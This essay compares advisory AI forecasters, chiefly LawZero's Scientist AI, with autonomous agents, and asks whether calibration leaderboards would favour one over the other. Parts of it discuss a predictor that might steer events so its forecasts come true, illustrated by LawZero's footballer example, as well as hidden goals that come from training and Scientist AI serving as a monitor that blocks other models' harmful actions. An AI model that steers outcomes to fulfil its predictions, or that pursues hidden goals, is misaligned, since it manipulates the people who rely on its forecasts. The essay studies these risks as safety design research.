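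The main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, software separates established facts from things people have said. A direct measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact. If a newspaper reports that a drug works, the data record only that the newspaper said so, and the Predictor has to give a probability that the drug works. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it.

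The Predictor then learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from the data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and uses them to reach its answer, so a person can inspect the reasoning.

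Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true.

Separate software decides whether to release each answer by comparing the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm too much, the user gets the output "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but releasing that figure would have a 30% chance of causing harm, so the software withholds it. A leaderboard that scored abstentions would have to distinguish cases like this, where the answer is withheld because it is dangerous, from abstentions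 due to uncertainty.

Scientist AI fits the premise about advisory systems well, because a proper score measures almost exactly what its Predictor is trained to do. But Bengio and colleagues want more than good calibration on average. They are especially concerned about confident falsehoods, and want the Predictor to be highly confident only when the evidence justifies it. Among the common scores, the log score comes closest to this aim.

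But a live leaderboard could undermine the design. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions of the Predictor by the errors they make after deployment, because this would favour versions that steer events. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on a public leaderboard would be doing the same, unless the forecasts stay sealed until the outcomes are known.

### What LawZero has tested

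Nobody has yet published evidence that Scientist AI forecasts well. The 2026 paper makes a mathematical argument about safety. Its main theorem is that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors found among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that this product should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not reward coordinating them. But they acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

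They suggest testing the argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They leave to future work measurements of how well the software separates facts from claims and how cautious the Predictor is. LawZero's research page describes an experiment on whether language models notice changes to their internal activity, which doesn't test forecasting or calibration. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), the organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

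LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that this design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If so, a leaderboard that rewarded accurate probabilities would also reward a kind of safety. But the claim covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that use the Predictor as a component.

### Better predictions through action

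The best-known argument against relying on advisory systems is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only computes and informs, while people approve and carry out every action. Branwen argues that tool AIs will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, because every problem involves choosing actions. Even a system that only predicts has to choose what to look up, what to calculate and when to stop. A system that learns to make these choices well should predict better than one that can't make them.

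The leading forecasting systems support this. Cassi's system, which ranked first on ForecastBench in July 2026, breaks each question into smaller ones and writes search queries. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it then retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models make forecasts from this material, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

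Bridgewater's system gives its agents more freedom. Several research the same question independently, and each chooses its searches based on what it has already found. Alur and colleagues write that this produces far better results than fixed searches. But the agents often disagree. When the researchers had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results when a supervising agent identified the disagreements and ran new searches to settle them.

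The system scored slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the market's gave a better score than the market's forecasts alone, so its research had added information that the prices didn't fully reflect.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that works through a question in up to ten steps. At each step, it can search the web, read a page, look up data or submit a forecast. It also updates a written record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. It can stop early if its confidence is high enough. Murphy runs the process five times and combines the results.

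On 400 past ForecastBench questions, this system had a Brier Index of 73.3, against 70.8 for the forecasts Cassi submitted at the time. A baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, with no language model, scored 69.9. Murphy's was the only system compared that clearly beat it. Keeping the written record improved the index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4. A check for leaked answers found later information in 1.5% of the search results that the system kept. Cassi has also improved its system since submitting those forecasts.

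*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates how much the software around a model improves its forecasts. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the top five systems with such software beat the same kind of model without it by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the review equates good software with about nine months of model progress. That estimate may be too high, because the top five systems in any tournament probably owe some of their lead to luck.

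Branwen is therefore right that taking actions improves predictions. But much of these systems' ability still comes from their language models, which learned a great deal by predicting fixed collections of text, and searching adds to that knowledge without replacing it.

### Are these forecasters agents?

These forecasters use tools over many steps, as agents do, but they leave the decision to someone else, as advisory systems do. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%. All of this work was research, and a person still had to decide whether to fund a project against colds.

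For a customer, the important difference is usually whether the system can change anything outside its own research. If a forecaster misreads a website, someone can question or ignore the bad probability it gives, but an agent that misreads a booking can cancel the wrong flight. In this sense, the forecasters remain advisory however many searches they run, and Branwen's argument doesn't show that they must become anything else. LawZero's design also allows searching, through separate software that people can inspect.

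LawZero is concerned with a different question, whether a system has goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two common training methods: imitating human writing and rewarding answers that people approve of. Murphy's forecaster runs on general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI, which developers typically train in both ways. A system like this can serve in an advisory role and still have the hidden goals LawZero wants to avoid, and a good Brier score would not show whether it has them.

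These forecasters also weaken the argument about leaderboards. To rank higher, a developer has to improve its system's planning, search and tool use, which autonomous agents also need. A calibration metric may therefore help advisory systems by making them more like agents.

### Whether agents gain less

Calibration could be worth more to an agent than to a forecaster if the agent's confidence determines when it asks for help.

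Suppose a company will let an agent work without review only if at most 2% of the unreviewed jobs fail. The agent has a 99% chance of success on 80 jobs out of 100 and a 54% chance on the other 20, so it succeeds on 90 on average. If its confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups, the company has to review every job unless the agent's overall success rate rises to 98%. If the agent can recognise the 20 hard jobs and asks for help with those, the company can let it do the other 80 without review, and about 1% of them will fail.

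In this example, better calibration makes autonomy easier to sell. A forecaster's customer still has to read even an accurate forecast and decide what to do, whereas an agent's customer can use reliable confidence estimates to remove people from most of the work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) similarly describes trustworthy confidence as essential if autonomous systems are to detect when they are too uncertain to act.

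Current agents can't do this well. For most of those in Princeton's reliability study, confidence was little use for choosing which jobs to review. Moore also found, in a preregistered study, that commercial models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An agent with the same bias would ask for help too rarely on hard jobs and too often on easy ones.

A headline score that included confidence wouldn't necessarily hurt the best agents, either. Subtracting the Brier score from the success rate gives 0.58 for the five most successful agents in the Princeton study and −0.10 for the five least successful. The gap between the two groups would grow from 44 points to 68, because the more successful agents also had better Brier scores.

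An advisory system could increase demand for agents. LawZero presents Scientist AI as a way to monitor other AI systems. Be Giant reports that it will first be used to watch models such as Claude and Gemini, estimate the chance that each action could cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. A company that trusted those estimates could give its agents more freedom.

This is still an argument about what customers would do, because the experiments on agents' confidence measured whether that confidence was accurate, not whether companies gave better-calibrated agents more freedom.

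### How well people use stated confidence

The market for calibrated advice depends partly on whether people can use it. The best-known experiment is reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured separately.

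In the first part, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' judgments. Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. They rightly trusted an answer less when it began with an admission of doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

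Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the cases where it already did rather than testing a new group. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

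This is probably because the participants knew little about the topics. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better one. Outside an experiment, a person could look the answer up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

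In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) did let all 192 participants search the web and follow links. Participants received eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from a language model that were right half the time. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

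None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays made people less sure of their own answers, and showing uncertainty for each step also made them check less themselves. This suggests that more detailed confidence figures may not make users more careful.

Better confidence figures might have helped more than those used in the experiment. The researchers deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of current models. They also balanced the questions by both correctness and level of uncertainty, so the figures may have given little indication of which answers were right.

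Several other studies also found that people respond to confidence without making better decisions:

- *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people accepted confident recommendations more often than doubtful ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. The difference was about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.14 points for whether the AI was right.
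- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. With its advice, they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have scored much higher by always accepting its answer.
- *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that AI advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI, while they did too little to check it.

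### Learning from feedback

People judge whether an AI is right much better when they quickly learn the correct answer. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were evenly divided, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the result after each of 50 rounds. The table shows how often they judged the AI correctly.

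| AI's confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, but many couldn't adjust to reversed confidence, and 44% of that group were still doing poorly near the end. This is another reason not to rank a leaderboard by calibration alone, since users with feedback can correct a consistent bias themselves.

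The task was easier than most real tasks. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, and an ideal observer could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time. Feedback was also immediate, while someone who relies on a forecast about 2030 may wait years for it.

The most useful confidence figures may also differ from person to person. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that people can learn more efficiently when to follow an AI if its confidence is in line with their own. A public leaderboard gives each system one score for all users, so it can't measure how well a system's confidence suits a particular user.

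These experiments weaken the premise that buyers would reward calibration, but mainly for individuals who read one answer at a time. A company can use software to send any answer below, for example, 80% confidence to an expert, so that no employee has to interpret the figure. The companies best able to use calibrated confidence may therefore be those that automate the decision, which would again help autonomous systems as well as advisory ones.

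### What buyers pay for

Some customers pay for forecasts. FutureSearch, which sells access to its forecasting system, argues that a lasting advantage of 0.01 in the Brier score matters to people who use the forecasts to make decisions. It has a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic supports it. If decision-makers' thresholds are evenly spread, a 0.01 improvement is worth an average of about $500 on a decision with $100,000 at stake. FutureSearch says the newest frontier models cost a little over $3 per forecast at maximum effort.

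Advice can therefore be very good value, but only for someone who has a large decision to make and is free to act on it. Investment firms such as Bridgewater, which built its own forecaster, make such decisions constantly. Most office workers don't, but many need help writing reports and fixing software.

The evidence that buyers prefer completed work is mostly indirect. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from a campaign that warns about advanced AI, says that developers are making agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Although the campaign has no reason to flatter the industry, it has one to portray the move towards agents as hard to stop. Anthropic's emphasis on finished projects in its launch announcements also suggests that buyers want completed work, but neither source records what customers spend.

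Branwen's argument also gives a reason to expect this demand. If a person has to approve and carry out every action, the work can't go faster than that person, and the customer pays for the person's time as well as the AI. A better-calibrated adviser reduces bad decisions, but a person still has to do the work of carrying decisions out.

A new ranking could still influence buyers choosing between similar products. A hospital that wants an assistant for its doctors might pick the one with the better Brier score. A company looking for a coding agent is less likely to buy a forecasting service instead after seeing a calibration table, because the service wouldn't write its code.

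### Which kind gets built

Calibration metrics would change which kind of system companies build only if the two kinds competed for something, such as money, computing power or researchers' time. They compete somewhat, but much less than the argument requires, because both often use the same models. Murphy's forecaster got its best results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the highest score on AgentAbstain's test of whether agents stop when they should. A developer that improved the model's calibration for one use would probably improve it for the other.

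There is also little evidence that training agents for calibration has to make them worse at their tasks. In Hathidara's experiment on household chores, calibration improved greatly while success rates stayed at about 20%. An agent that asks for help more often will finish fewer jobs alone, but a score that gives credit for asking at the right time would account for this.

The choice of tests probably matters more than the scoring rule. A leaderboard that replaced its software tasks with forecasting questions would give developers a reason to work on forecasting, even if it ranked systems by accuracy. If it kept the software tasks and also scored each agent's confidence, developers would have a reason to build agents that ask questions when they are uncertain.
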